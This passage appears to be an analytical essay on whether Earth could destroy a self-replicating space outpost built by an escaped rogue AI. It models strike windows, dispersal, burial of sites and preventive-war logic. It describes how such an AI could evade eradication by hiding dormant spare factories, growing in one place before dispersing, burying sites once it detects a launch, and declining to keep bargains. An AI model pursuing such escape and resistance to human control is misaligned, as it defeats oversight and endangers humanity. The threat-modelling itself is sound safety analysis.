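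An outpost differs from a pest infestation in several ways, some of which favour Earth. A factory is much larger than a rat, stays in one place and gives off a lot of heat. An early outpost would have tens of sites rather than tens of thousands. Pest controllers also have to avoid poisoning other wildlife, whereas most of the Moon has nothing to protect.

Other differences favour the AI. A small animal population may die out because the last few cannot find mates, but one complete factory is enough to start again. The goats on Raoul Island learned to avoid hunters by surviving them. An AI could work out in advance how people would search, and a site that survived an attack could send all the others data on what had happened. Pests also spread without a plan, so past success rates may overstate the chance of eradicating an opponent that chose its sites to make eradication fail.

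### What dispersal costs the AI

Spreading out slows growth, because a factory in transit produces nothing. Suppose an outpost would double every year if all its new factories started work at once. If each factory first spends a year travelling to another asteroid, Binder's delay formula gives a doubling time of about 19 months, and the outpost takes 10.4 years to reach 100 sites instead of 6.6. If making the vehicle and fuel for each trip also takes half as much production capacity as making the factory, the outpost takes nearly 14 years. On the Moon the trips are short, so the need to make vehicles and fuel would slow growth more than travel time would.

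Each site also needs its own copy of every essential machine. Suppose a chip plant weighs as much as ten factories. Giving every site its own plant, instead of having them share one, would make each site 11 times as heavy. The outpost would then need about 3.5 more doublings to reach 100 complete sites, which would take about three and a half years if it doubled every year.

The AI could avoid much of the delay by growing in one place first and spreading out later. Leaving aside the resources needed for vehicles, it could build 100 factories side by side in 6.6 years and then send out 99 of them at once. It would have 100 working sites after 7.6 years, nearly three years sooner than if it had dispersed each factory as it was built. But until the factories left, a few weapons could destroy the entire outpost.

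This plan would be dangerous for a government that judged the threat by counting sites. It would see one site for more than six years, and then 100 within a year. If a strike took a year to arrive, the government would have to order it no later than 5.6 years in to catch the factories before they left. A better measure of the threat would be the number of complete seeds the outpost could send away.

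The AI could survive an attack with far fewer than 100 sites, however. Once it had 16 factories, it could send one away as a spare and lose only about five weeks of growth. An outpost with one large site and two or three spares would grow almost as fast as one that never dispersed, and Earth would have to find every spare to eradicate it. If people already knew about the main site, they could make that search much easier by tracking everything that left it.

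## What hardening and distance add

An AI that keeps no hidden spares could still protect its outpost by making each site hard to destroy or by building far from Earth. Hardening, for example by burying a factory under rock, raises the number of strikes needed to destroy each site. Distance lengthens the response delay and gives the AI time to prepare for an attack it has seen coming. Both mean that Earth has to act earlier. For hardening, Earth has to act a certain number of doublings earlier, which is less time if the outpost grows faster. The extra time needed because of distance doesn't depend on the growth rate, so distance matters more relative to hardening when the outpost grows quickly.

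### Comparing hardening with delay

In the earlier example, Earth has 200 strikes and each site takes two, so Earth can destroy 100 sites. If the AI makes every site eight times harder to destroy, each takes 16 strikes and Earth can destroy only 12 sites. The outpost passes that limit three doublings sooner, because three doublings multiply its size by eight. That is three months sooner for an outpost that doubles monthly and three years sooner for one that doubles yearly. A flight one year longer shortens the window by a year at either growth rate, as long as Earth's arsenal stays the same size.

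The table starts from a response delay of three months and makes one change at a time.

| Doubling time | Original window | Sites eight times harder | Flight one year longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 3.6 months | About 20 days | Already closed |
| Four months | 23.6 months | 11.6 months | 11.6 months |
| One year | 6.4 years | 3.4 years | 5.4 years |
| Five years | 33 years | 18 years | 32 years |

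Hardening and a year's flight reduce Earth's chances equally when the outpost's doubling time is four months. The better-supported estimates for an early outpost run from several months to two years, and across most of that range hardening reduces Earth's chances more.

Hardening also slows the outpost's growth. If burial doubled the resources needed to build each site, an outpost that would otherwise double every year would double every two years. It would then take 7.3 years to outgrow Earth's arsenal, compared with 6.6 years if it left its sites in the open. In this example, hardening every site from the start helps the AI only if it adds less than about 80% to the resources each site needs.

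Many important military sites on Earth are buried too deep for conventional weapons to reach, according to the National Research Council's *Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons* (2005). The study calculated that even a one-megaton nuclear weapon detonated a few metres underground could reliably destroy targets only down to about 300 metres. Raymond Jeanloz, one of its authors, says in NPR's *Why America’s giant bunker-busting bombs may have failed to reach their target* that digging deeper is cheaper and easier than penetrating to that depth.

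Two strikes per site may therefore be optimistic. In June 2025 the United States dropped 12 of its largest conventional bombs on Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow, six at each of two ventilation shafts. According to the briefing in DTRA's *Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Gen. Dan Caine credits members* (2025), an officer at the agency, which specialises in deeply buried targets, had studied the site for more than 15 years. At 12 strikes per site, 200 weapons would cover 16 sites, and an outpost that doubled yearly would pass that number after about four years.

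### Growth during the flight

The next table shows how many times larger an outpost would be when the weapons arrived than when they left Earth. It excludes growth during preparation for the flight.

| Target | Assumed flight | Doubling monthly | Doubling yearly | Doubling every five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Moon | 3 days | 1.07 times | 1.006 times | 1.001 times |
| Near-Earth asteroid | 10 months | 1,024 times | 1.8 times | 1.12 times |
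| Main belt, fast flight | 5 months | 32 times | 1.3 times | 1.06 times |
| Main belt, flight using the least fuel | 15 months | 33,000 times | 2.4 times | 1.19 times |

The Apollo crews took three days to reach the Moon, but according to Space Odyssey Hub's *New Horizons*, the Pluto-bound New Horizons probe crossed the Moon's orbit nine hours after launch. Nearly all of the delay in responding to a lunar outpost would therefore come from deciding on the strike and preparing it.

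The ten-month flight to a near-Earth asteroid is an assumption based on the DART mission. It is longer than the fast flight to the main belt, even though most near-Earth asteroids come much closer to Earth, because the fast flight is based on New Horizons, which left Earth at exceptional speed. According to *Timeline of New Horizons*, the probe passed about 102,000 kilometres from an asteroid in the belt 145 days after launch, but it was not meant to hit it. An attacker with a particular target would have to launch when the target was in a suitable place, and a heavier weapon would probably have to fly more slowly.

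The 15-month flight time assumes the lowest-energy path to the middle of the belt. Earth and an asteroid there line up for such a flight only about once every 15 months. A government that just missed one launch opportunity could therefore wait 15 months for the next and another 15 for the weapons to arrive. In those 30 months, an outpost that doubled yearly would grow to almost six times its original size.

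Distance can slow the outpost's growth as well as delay the weapons, because sunlight is weaker farther from the Sun. Suppose an outpost on a near-Earth asteroid doubles every year, and solar panels make up a fifth of its equipment by mass, roughly their share in NASA's 1980 factory design. In the middle of the asteroid belt, it would need about seven times as many panels for the same power. The extra panels would raise its doubling time to a little over two years, so it would reach 100 sites in about 15 years instead of 6.6. Earth would gain far more time from the slower growth than it lost to the longer flight. An outpost with nuclear reactors would avoid this slowdown, but the AI would have to find uranium and build the reactors, or bring them from elsewhere.

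### What the AI could do with the warning

A ground-launched missile gives a satellite's operators little time to react, according to Reesman and Wilson (2020). An AI on the Moon might have three days, and one on an asteroid might have months, if it saw the launch and recognized it as an attack.

Iran had a few days of warning before the attack on Fordow, and Caine said that it used them to try to cover the ventilation shafts with concrete. The planners knew about the covers and assigned the first bomb at each shaft to remove them, so two of the 12 bombs were used to remove the concrete.

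In ten months, an outpost that doubled every year could build protective structures and spare parts equal to nearly 60% of the mass of its existing equipment, if it stopped expanding as soon as it detected the launch. On the Moon, with three days' warning, it could build only about 0.6%. If burying every site took new equipment equal to half the outpost's mass and made each site eight times harder to destroy, the AI could leave its distant factories in the open until Earth launched and still bury them before the weapons arrived. Destroying the outpost would take eight times as many strikes as it would have at launch, compared with 1.8 times as many if the outpost had simply kept growing. An attacker would therefore have to plan for the protection a distant outpost could add during the flight as well as the protection it already had.

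The AI could also try to stop the weapons on the way. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, a forum post about asteroids as weapons, argues that slow travel across deep space removes surprise, and that a defender only has to push the asteroid off course. In the post, Earth is the defender, but Earth's weapons would face the same problem on their way to an outpost.

High speed shortens the warning, but it makes buried sites harder to reach. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Threats Go Deep* (1997), George Ullrich, then deputy director of the US Defense Special Weapons Agency, explained that above a certain speed a penetrating weapon destroys itself as it enters the rock and doesn't go as deep as a slower one would. The Fordow bombs moved down the shaft at more than 300 metres per second. Anything sent from Earth that reaches the Moon without braking hits the surface at at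 least about 2,400 metres per second.

A weapon could carry fuel to slow itself down, which would make it heavier, or it could carry a nuclear warhead and explode at the surface. The National Research Council estimates that a surface explosion needs 15 to 25 times the yield of one a few metres underground to destroy the same deep target. That estimate is for rock on Earth, and the ground on the Moon or an asteroid may transmit the shock differently.

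### Equipment that has to stay on the surface

Buried factories would still depend on equipment above ground. Solar panels must face the Sun, radiators must face cold space, and vehicles must cross the surface to bring in ore. An attacker might therefore stop an outpost from growing without reaching the machines underground.

Military planners already attack buried sites on Earth by cutting off their power, communications or ventilation instead of trying to smash them. Major General Gary Curtin, Ullrich's director, called this "functional kill" and said it puts a facility out of action for a time, "but not forever". Ullrich added that no underground facility can do without outside power and water over the long term.

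Solar-powered equipment in space is also vulnerable to shading. *Military Implications of an SPS*, an early study of satellites that would beam solar power to Earth, suggests that an attacker could cut the satellites' power by unfolding large, thin sheets between their collectors and the Sun. To block the whole Sun at Earth's distance, a sheet would have to stay no farther from the collector than about 100 times its own width. An attacker could probably keep one there beside a small asteroid, but not above a lunar crater.

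Commenter Jordan Stone argued on a forum that a cheap projectile could wreck a giant space laser. That may be true of one connected structure that has to keep an exact shape to focus a beam, but it would not be true of a swarm of separate collectors. If each weapon wrecked everything within 500 metres, destroying collectors with a combined area equal to Earth's disc would take about 160 million weapons. An early outpost with a few arrays, each 100 metres across, might lose them all to a handful of weapons.

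The reply in *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* was that the AI could build further out. That would give it more warning, but a solar-powered outpost would need more panels, exposing more equipment.

Future space industry may be less fragile than today's satellites suggest. *AI takeover using space assets* describes the hardware now in space as remote, expensive and hard to manufacture, whereas almost all the US infrastructure that relies on it has backups that could take over within hours to weeks. An outpost that made its own solar panels could keep spares too, and replace losses without waiting for a rocket.

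How long a surface strike would stop growth depends on how much equipment it destroys and how much survives to start the repairs. Suppose surface equipment makes up a share s of the outpost, a strike leaves a fraction r of it working, and output falls to that same fraction. If the AI then devotes all its remaining output to repairs, it needs

s · T · log₂(1/r)

to get back to full production, where T is the normal doubling time. An outpost that doubles yearly, has a fifth of its mass in solar panels and loses 99% of them would need about 16 months. If the strike had destroyed 99% of the whole outpost, regrowth would take 6.6 years. Hitting the radiators and vehicles as well would raise s and lengthen the delay. If r were zero, the outpost could not restart at all, so an AI that expected an attack would probably store some folded panels or a small reactor underground. A reserve of 10% instead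 of 1% would halve the 16 months to eight.

A surviving core therefore weakens the argument from fragility but does not defeat it, because Earth could strike the surface again. If wrecking the exposed equipment at a site takes two weapons and destroying the buried factory takes 16, Earth could eradicate only 12 sites with 200 weapons, but it could stop 100 from growing. If the outpost doubled every year, Earth could still suppress it for about three years after it had become too large to eradicate. To keep 100 sites suppressed, Earth would need another 200 weapons every 16 months, or more often if the AI built up larger reserves. The AI could also duplicate the equipment its factories depended on. The National Research Council found that the most hardened military sites on Earth typically have redundant power, ventilation and communications.

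According to the Arms Control Association, unnamed officials told CNN after the June 2025 strikes on Iran that the country's centrifuges were largely intact, although the Trump administration disputed such accounts. A year later, satellite images showed little movement at Fordow or the other two sites the United States had struck, but work was continuing at Pickaxe Mountain, another underground site (Ynet's *Iran’s 'insurance policy'?* (2026)). By September the Pentagon was testing munitions that might penetrate deeper than the bombs used on Fordow, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran’s Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump’s military options* (2026). A damaged site may thus stay idle for a long time, even if some of its machinery survives, while construction continues at a site the attacker has not struck.

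## Whether Earth's capacity to strike would keep pace

In the examples so far, Earth had 200 strikes. No government has announced a weapon that can reach even the Moon, so the true number today is probably zero. Earth would have to assemble its first strikes from rockets, spacecraft and warheads built for other purposes, then keep adding more while the outpost grew.

### What Earth could deliver now

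A strike on a distant site needs a weapon, a spacecraft to carry it, a rocket that can send both away from Earth, and guidance that can find the target at the end of the flight. Whichever of these runs out first limits how many strikes Earth can make. If Earth had 4,000 warheads and 300 rockets but only 20 guided spacecraft, each carrying one warhead, it could make 20 strikes.

Rockets are fairly plentiful. McDowell's *Satellite statistics*, on Jonathan's Space Pages, lists a record 329 attempts to reach orbit in 2025 and 227 in 2026 up to late September, a pace that would give about 300 for the year. The slowdown continued in October, which had 21 launches worldwide according to *Falcon 9 летает всё реже, но это самая востребованная ракета октября* (Dexter, 2026). SpaceX's Falcon 9 made ten of them, though it was flying less often than before.

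However, only two of the 227 attempts sent anything more than 150,000 kilometres from Earth, which is less than halfway to the Moon. Large rockets are also scarce. According to Payload's *2025 Orbital Launch Attempts by Country*, Falcon 9 made 165 of the 181 American attempts in 2025, while three bigger rockets flew eight times in total (five Starship tests, two New Glenns and one Vulcan). China also has a heavy rocket, the Long March 5.

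Starship, the largest rocket ever flown, first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, after 13 flights that SpaceX deliberately kept suborbital (Foust, *Starship (finally) reaches orbit*, 2026). Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test* (2026) reports that it reached orbit again on 13 November and released 26 satellites, but its booster came down in the Gulf of Mexico instead of returning to the launch tower. To carry a heavy load to the Moon, a Starship would have to refuel in orbit, which SpaceX has not yet tried.

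Governments could launch small weapons without Starship. NASA's DART spacecraft weighed about 610 kilograms at launch. To leave low orbit, a craft that heavy needs roughly 1.4 tonnes of fuel and engine, so the whole package weighs about two tonnes. According to Jonathan's Space Pages, the satellites launched in 2025 weighed a record 3,194 tonnes, about as much as 1,500 such packages. If governments commandeered an eighth of that capacity, they could launch 200 weapons in a year.

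### What DART showed

The spacecraft are harder to obtain. DART is the only real test of deliberately hitting an asteroid. On 26 September 2022 it flew into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres across, at roughly six kilometres a second. Its camera could not pick out Dimorphos until about an hour before impact, so the craft had to steer itself. It struck about 25 metres from the centre, which is accurate enough to hit a factory the size of NASA's 1980 design.

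But astronomers knew Dimorphos's orbit well, and nothing there tried to evade the spacecraft or shoot it down. The collision also released less energy than three tonnes of TNT. A similar impact would wreck whatever it hit, but it probably wouldn't destroy everything within 500 metres, as an earlier example assumed a strike would. A 300-kiloton nuclear warhead releases about 100,000 times as much energy.

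DART took a little over five years from NASA's approval of the preliminary design to the impact, and cost about $325 million. At that price, 200 copies would cost $65 billion, although copies are usually much cheaper than the original. Industry can build spacecraft in bulk once it has a design, since rockets launched 4,526 satellites in 2025. Most of the delay would come from designing and testing the first working weapon.

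### Why thousands of warheads are not thousands of strikes

The world has far more nuclear warheads than it could send to the outpost. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that there were 12,187 in January 2026. Militaries held 9,745 of them for possible use and had deployed 4,012 of those with missiles and aircraft, including 2,100 to 2,200 on high alert.

Those missiles cannot reach the Moon. An intercontinental missile accelerates its warheads to about seven kilometres a second, which carries them roughly 1,200 kilometres up before they fall back to Earth. A weapon bound for the Moon must reach about 11 kilometres a second. The warheads' arming and fusing systems also suit a flight of half an hour rather than ten months.

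Engineers can work around the first problem. In 2013 the Minotaur V, a rocket made from three stages of a retired American nuclear missile and two added stages, sent a 383-kilogram NASA probe to the Moon. So old missiles could supply some of the launchers, but each would still need new upper stages and a guided spacecraft, which Earth lacks.

Recent weapons programmes do not suggest that governments would produce these quickly. Kristensen and Korda report that the new American intercontinental missile, Sentinel, is at least four years late and about 81% over budget. Russia's Sarmat is more than eight years late, and most of its test launches have failed. Both replace older intercontinental missiles, which the two countries have been building since the 1950s. But neither country has been in much of a hurry, and a government that feared for its survival might accept risks and costs that peacetime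 programmes avoid.

Starting from so little would greatly shorten the window for a decision. In the usual example, where the outpost doubles every year and weapons take a year to arrive, 200 strikes give Earth 5.6 years to decide. With 20 strikes it would have 2.3 years, and with two it would have none. If Earth had to order all 200 strikes after deciding to attack, and building and flying them took five years, it would have 1.6 years to decide.

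### If Earth's arsenal grows too

Earth could also keep building up its capacity to strike. The next table applies the window formula to the usual example, starting with 200 strikes and varying only how fast that number grows. The last column gives the number of strikes Earth would need ready at the last useful moment.

| Earth's strike capacity doubles every | Window | Strikes needed at the end |
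|---|---|---|
| It never grows | 5.6 years | 200 |
| 5 years | 7.1 years | About 530 |
| 3 years | 8.5 years | About 1,400 |
| 2 years | 11.3 years | 10,000 |
| 18 months | 16.9 years | 500,000 |
| 1 year | Never closes | No limit |

If Earth's capacity to strike doubled every two years, the window would double from 5.6 years to about 11. But an attack at the end of that window would take 10,000 strikes, slightly more than the number of nuclear warheads in the world's military stockpiles. If Earth's capacity grew as fast as the outpost, Earth could put off the attack indefinitely, though the war would double in size with each year of delay.

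The 11-year figure also depends on Earth expanding its arsenal from the day the outpost starts to grow. If nobody notices the outpost for four years, and Earth's capacity starts doubling only then, the window lasts 7.3 years instead of 11.3. Earth's growth adds little time against a very fast-growing outpost. If the outpost doubles every month and weapons take three months to arrive, a capacity that doubles every two years extends the window from 3.6 months to 3.8.

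If Earth's capacity to strike grows faster than the outpost, Earth can regain the ability to destroy the outpost after losing it. Suppose the outpost has 1,000 sites and doubles every year, while Earth has 200 strikes and doubles them every six months. With a one-year delay, Earth could destroy the outpost if it made the decision 4.3 years later, by which time it would have 80,000 strikes. So a large industrial power that can out-build the outpost can recover from a late start, provided the outpost does not attack first.

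Doubling every two years would roughly match SpaceX's recent launch growth. Newser's *SpaceX Continues Its Record-Setting Streak* (2026) gives the company's yearly totals from 2020 to 2025 as 25, 31, 61, 96, 134 and 165, a doubling time of just under two years, though growth had slowed to 23% by the last year. Worldwide launch attempts rose by 25% in 2025, according to Aviation Week's *SpaceOps* (2026), a rate that would double them about every three years, but they seem to have fallen in 2026. AIAA's *SpaceX and China Power Record-Breaking Year for Orbital Launches* (2026) reports SpaceNews's view that future growth may depend on different factors from those behind the recent surge.

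Launch companies respond to customers, however, and demand for satellite launches is limited. Arms races are a better guide to what a frightened government can do. The United States had about 300 nuclear warheads in 1950 and about 18,600 in 1960, so its stockpile doubled every 20 months on average. During the Second World War, annual US aircraft production rose from about 6,000 in 1940 to more than 96,000 in 1944, doubling every year on average.

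In both cases the country already had a working design, and the growth eventually stopped. Still, the two cases suggest that once a weapon exists, a government that wants it badly enough can sustain a doubling time of one to two years for several years.

### Whether Earth would run out of room

An AI-run industry might let Earth do better than that. Anyone who knows how to build self-copying factories in space could presumably build them on Earth too, with oil, air and suppliers at hand. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) presents an economic version of this argument. It examines whether the country leading in AI could come to produce more than 99% of the world's output.

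Today an economy twice the size of another does not grow faster because of its size, so the ratio between them stays the same if both grow at the same rate. Davidson argues that this could change once output can buy labour, in the form of AI and robots. More output then means more workers, who produce still more output, and the growth rate itself rises. In his simple model, an economy that starts at size Y₀ has, after time t, the size

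Y₀ / (1 − k · Y₀ · t),

where k is a constant. Its growth rate at any moment is k times its current size, so an economy ten times as large grows ten times as fast. The leader pulls further and further ahead. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth this much.

Davidson raises several objections to his own model, and two of them bear on an outpost. The first is that no country makes everything it needs, so one that stopped trading would have to recreate missing industries, such as advanced chipmaking, and might lose much of its output for a while. An outpost would face an extreme form of this problem. The second, which he finds fairly convincing, is that countries that lag behind can copy the leader's technology instead of inventing their own. Copying might favor the outpost, because a rogue AI could learn from Earth's published research and stolen files, while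 Earth might learn little about the outpost's technology beyond what telescopes could show.

If an outpost and Earth both followed Davidson's rule, the outpost would never catch up. People use about 20 million megawatts of power, ten million times as much as the two-megawatt lunar factory module described earlier. In a discussion of the space race, Davidson guessed that growth on Earth could cover so many orders of magnitude that one side would gain a decisive advantage without leaving the planet, though he said he might be wrong.

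Davidson was replying to a forum post that divides the struggle for the long-term future into three stages, for control of Earth, then the solar system, then the galaxy. The post's author answered that Earth must eventually reach a limit, or at least grow more slowly than solar collectors around the Sun could. Davidson's own essay similarly says that without new resources, a leading country would eventually reach the limits of technology and stop growing, and the others would catch up. If that country took the solar system's resources while it was ahead, its lead could become permanent.

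An outpost in space could ultimately draw on far more energy than is available on Earth. Collectors that caught a thousandth of the Sun's output would gather about 20 billion times as much energy as people now use, and about two million times as much as reaches Earth as sunlight. The forum post gives the first figure as 700 million, which appears to be a mistake.

But the difference would matter only much later. Human energy use could double 13 times before it equalled the sunlight striking the planet. Waste heat might stop growth sooner. If nuclear power stations gave off 1% as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun, they would warm the planet by about 2°C, but human energy use could still double nearly six times before reaching that limit. Starting with one two-megawatt module, the outpost would need to double 23 times to reach humanity's present energy use. In the usual example, the window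 for a strike closes before the outpost has doubled seven times.

At 100 sites, the outpost would use about 200 megawatts, a hundred-thousandth of the power people use on Earth. Earth would therefore have enough industry to keep pace, and would fall behind only if it put too little of that industry into weapons that could reach the outpost, or started too late. Whether governments would divert enough industry in time is a separate question.

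### What a head start is worth

The forum post gives most weight to the advantage of moving first. It estimates that an actor that launches some solar collectors and uses their power to make more would have about 80 times the original collector area after four years and about 150 times after five. If the first actor had spent $500 million, a rival that noticed after four years would have to spend $40 billion to match it, and might be unable to build and launch so much equipment at once.

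These figures are hard to check because they probably come from the author's unpublished reworking of Armstrong and Sandberg's Mercury plan. They also do not fit a steady growth rate. An 80-fold rise in four years means doubling about every seven and a half months, but going from 80 to 150 in the fifth year means doubling about every 13 months. Either growth slows early or the two estimates rest on different assumptions. A commenter objected more generally that most of the necessary technology does not exist, and that an effort to develop it quickly would be larger than the Apollo programme and difficult to hide. The author gave only about a 20% chance that somebody could disguise such a project, and then only briefly.

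More importantly for a military race, the estimate assumes that nobody attacks, because countries have effectively outlawed conflict in space and a rival can respond only by building more collectors. An attacker does not have to match the outpost's size. If the number of sites grew in proportion to the number of collectors, the outpost would have 80 sites after four years, and Earth could destroy them with 160 strikes. After five years it would have 150 sites, and Earth would need 300 strikes. With 200 strikes and a one-year delay, Earth would have about 3.4 years to decide. The $40 billion is the cost of catching up, and a few hundred missiles might well cost less.

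A head start in technology could be harder to overcome than one in equipment. In a discussion of Davidson's essay, another commenter imagined an AI-led country making progress at 100 times the normal speed. A six-month lead would then equal 50 years of ordinary military progress. Engineers trying to copy the leader's machines would still work at human speed, so each machine would be obsolete by the time they understood it. Davidson replied that if AI speeds up invention, it should also speed up copying. The commenter agreed, but only if the followers had similarly good AI.

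How fast Earth could grow against a rogue AI also depends on whether people have trustworthy AI systems about as good as the rogue one. If they did, Earth could probably invent faster, because it would have far more computers to run them on than an early outpost would. If the rogue AI was much better than anything people dared to use, Earth might have to rely on human engineers and ordinary factories. An escape might itself put Earth in that position, because governments could respond by shutting down the AI systems that ran their own industry.

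### Whether the AI would already have won on Earth

A space race might never happen, because an AI that could run mines, refineries, robot factories and rockets without human help might use the same abilities to take over Earth. It would then have no need to hide on the Moon, and the conflict to worry about would be the one on Earth.

If the AI could act freely on Earth, where factories and suppliers already exist, it could expand faster there than from a small outpost on the Moon. If it controlled the armed forces' computers or the launch companies, Earth could not strike the outpost, however much industry it had. In these cases the AI would already have won before its first machine landed, and it would be too late for military action against the outpost.

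A calculation in Davidson's essay, though, casts doubt on the objection's assumption that being able to build an industry means being able to defeat people quickly. He imagines one AI company trying to acquire more physical equipment than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion worth. If the company started with $1 trillion and its equipment doubled every month, it would succeed in nine months. He would bet against such fast growth immediately after human-level AI arrives, although he later came to think it more plausible if a burst of AI self-improvement came first. At one doubling a year, the company would need almost nine years, which would give governments plenty of time to notice and step in.

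The AI could be good enough to solve the difficult engineering problem it would face on the Moon, with no human opponents nearby, and still fail on Earth, where it would have to beat armies, police forces and billions of people who could interfere with it.

So the objection fails if people defeated or contained the AI on Earth after it had sent a seed into space. They might have shut down every copy they could find in data centres, then discovered months later that a lander was building excavators. The objection also fails in the scenario described at the start, where AIs that obey their operators defend Earth but leave space unclaimed.

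The likelihood of these cases is a matter of judgement. The forum post's author, who takes the danger in space more seriously than most, thought the long-term future was about 70% likely to be decided on Earth and 30% likely to be decided in the race for the solar system. The author also thought a sufficiently superior intelligence on Earth might defeat an opponent that controlled a vast fleet of solar collectors. These percentages cover countries and companies as well as rogue AIs, so they are at best a loose guide.

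An outpost matters only if people on Earth are still fighting, and they might be strong. People who had contained a rogue AI once would know what they were facing, and AIs that had helped to beat it could also help to build missiles. But the fight could have done a lot of damage. Launch capacity is concentrated enough to be an easy target, since SpaceX alone made 170 of the world's 329 launch attempts in 2025. If the fight left only 20 strikes out of 200, the survivors would have 2.3 years instead of 5.6 to decide whether to strike an outpost that doubled yearly. If they could then double their arsenal every year too, they would have no deadline.

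## Whether governments would decide in time

A government with hundreds of missiles ready could still argue for too long about using them. The window in the earlier examples is physical, and it ends when a strike ordered that day would arrive too late. A government also needs a political window, a period in which it has enough evidence and support to give the order. Evidence that an outpost is hostile takes time to gather, and the chance of destroying the outpost falls in the meantime. If the political window opens after the physical one has closed, any strike will come too late to eradicate the outpost.

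In the usual example, with yearly doubling, 200 strikes and a one-year delay, the last useful day to decide comes after 5.6 years. Suppose astronomers notice unexplained heat after two years, when the outpost has four sites. Investigators take a year to rule out a company project that has gone wrong. Governments then take three years to agree that a rogue AI controls the machines and to attack them. They decide about four months too late, although nobody was especially slow.

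### Why promises from a growing rival are hard to trust

Political scientists call an attack meant to stop a rival from growing stronger a *preventive war*. The political scientist Jack Levy describes its logic as "better now than later". But war harms both sides, so there should be a peaceful settlement that both would prefer. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why rational leaders may fail to reach one.

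Each side in a dispute has reason to hide what it knows about its own strength. Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Japan knew far more about Russia's forces in the region than Russia knew about Japan's. Russia refused to compromise because its leaders thought Japan would not dare attack. Japan couldn't correct them, because Russia had no reason to believe a claim of strength, and proof might have given away Japan's war plan. A rogue AI that had secretly built a weapon for retaliation would face the same difficulty, and governments on Earth might attack because they didn't know about the weapon.

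The other reason is the *commitment problem*: a side that is growing stronger cannot make a binding promise not to use its strength later. Before 1914, German leaders feared what Russia would do in the Balkans once its army had grown. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but nobody could have held it to that promise. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany more willing to risk war, though he does not think it caused the First World War by itself. He stresses that the problem can lead to war even if both sides understand each other perfectly and the declining side doesn't expect an attack, because that side fears the peace it would have to accept later.

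Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) gives a simple condition for this kind of war. Suppose both sides care about the long run, and whoever wins takes everything. The rising side's chance of winning is about to go up by Δ, and fighting would destroy a fraction d of what they are fighting over. The declining side does better to attack at once if

Δ · (1 − d) > d.

If Earth's chance of beating an outpost were about to fall from 80% to 20%, Δ would be 0.6, and attacking would make sense if the war destroyed less than 37.5% of what was at stake. If the chance were about to fall by only five percentage points, that threshold would be about 5%. Fast growth makes the problem so severe, and a self-sufficient outpost could grow much faster than any country.

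Powell describes another reason for war that also applies to an outpost. A state may attack because guarding against a threat forever would cost more than trying to remove it. In an earlier example, Earth needed 800 weapons a year to suppress an outpost it could no longer eradicate. A government that expected to pay for that many weapons every year would have a reason to strike early, even if it thought suppression would work.

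Fearon also points out that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up part of its new strength. An AI might agree to stop at ten sites, or to keep importing some essential material, like the salt in Ellery's factory design. Telescopes could count working sites by their heat, but a dormant spare site would be much harder to rule out.

Other parts of the theory fit an AI less well. In Fearon's model of preventive war, each side knows what the other wants, but people might have no idea what a rogue AI wanted. The model also has only two sides, each acting as a single unit, but the AI's copies on Earth might not keep a bargain made by the copy on the Moon, and no government could promise that all the others would leave the outpost alone. So the AI would have reason to keep growing even if somebody offered it a fair deal.

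### Whether leaders would see a window that wasn't there

The idea of a window comes from the study of wars between states. In his MIT course notes, *Military Power and the Causes of War*, Stephen Van Evera argues that big changes in relative power make declining states more aggressive and rising states' promises less credible. They also make leaders hurry. In 1939, for example, the Soviet Union cut short its talks with Finland, and Finland misjudged how far the Soviets would go.

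But Van Evera thinks such windows are "common in perception, rare in reality". He cites the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck, who called preventive war "suicide from fear of death". In *Causes of War*, he blames many modern wars on leaders who saw dangers of this kind where none existed.

That is a good reason to distrust anyone who says Earth must strike at once. Still, the relative power of large states seldom changes very fast, whereas a self-sufficient outpost that doubled every year really would leave only a limited time in which an attack could succeed. Astronomers could check its growth by measuring its heat. The more likely mistakes would be to take an ordinary lunar factory for a self-copying one, or to assume that an outpost doubled every month when it doubled every two years. With a two-year doubling time and a one-year delay, governments would have 12 years to decide, which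 is long enough to measure the growth before attacking.

Evidence about the AI's aims could be slower to arrive. Powell recalls that in 1938, after Germany annexed Austria, a senior British official thought this might be the first step in an expansion eastwards but warned against rushing to conclusions. Britain became more confident that it could not satisfy Hitler only after he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939. By then Germany also had the Czech arms factories. What Britain learned about Germany made war more likely, but Germany had grown stronger in the meantime.

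### How much evidence is enough

The following example, like the window model, uses invented numbers. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an outpost is hostile. A strike now has an 80% chance of destroying it. If governments wait until they are certain, the chance of success drops to 20%. Let L be the loss that they avert by destroying a hostile outpost, and C the cost of attacking a harmless one. Ignoring the cost of a justified strike, the expected value of each policy is:

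- **Strike now:** 0.2 × 0.8 × L − 0.8 × C = 0.16L − 0.8C
- **Wait for certainty:** 0.2 × 0.2 × L = 0.04L

Striking now is better only if 0.12L is greater than 0.8C, or L is more than about 6.7 times C. The next table shows how this ratio changes with the strength of the evidence and how much is lost by waiting, assuming a strike now has an 80% chance of success.

| Chance that the outpost is hostile | Ratio needed if waiting cuts success to 20% | Ratio needed if waiting cuts success to 70% |
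|---|---|---|
| 1% | 165 | 990 |
| 5% | 32 | 190 |
| 20% | 6.7 | 40 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 10 |

If waiting did not reduce the chance of success, striking before governments were certain would never be worthwhile. When an outpost grows slowly, waiting reduces that chance very little.

Even a 1% chance that the machines are hostile would justify a strike if the alternative were human extinction and a mistake would only wreck a factory. But the machines might belong to another country, which might take their destruction as an act of war. If the chance that they are hostile is 20%, waiting is better when a mistaken attack has more than a 15% chance of causing a disaster as bad as the one it was meant to avert.

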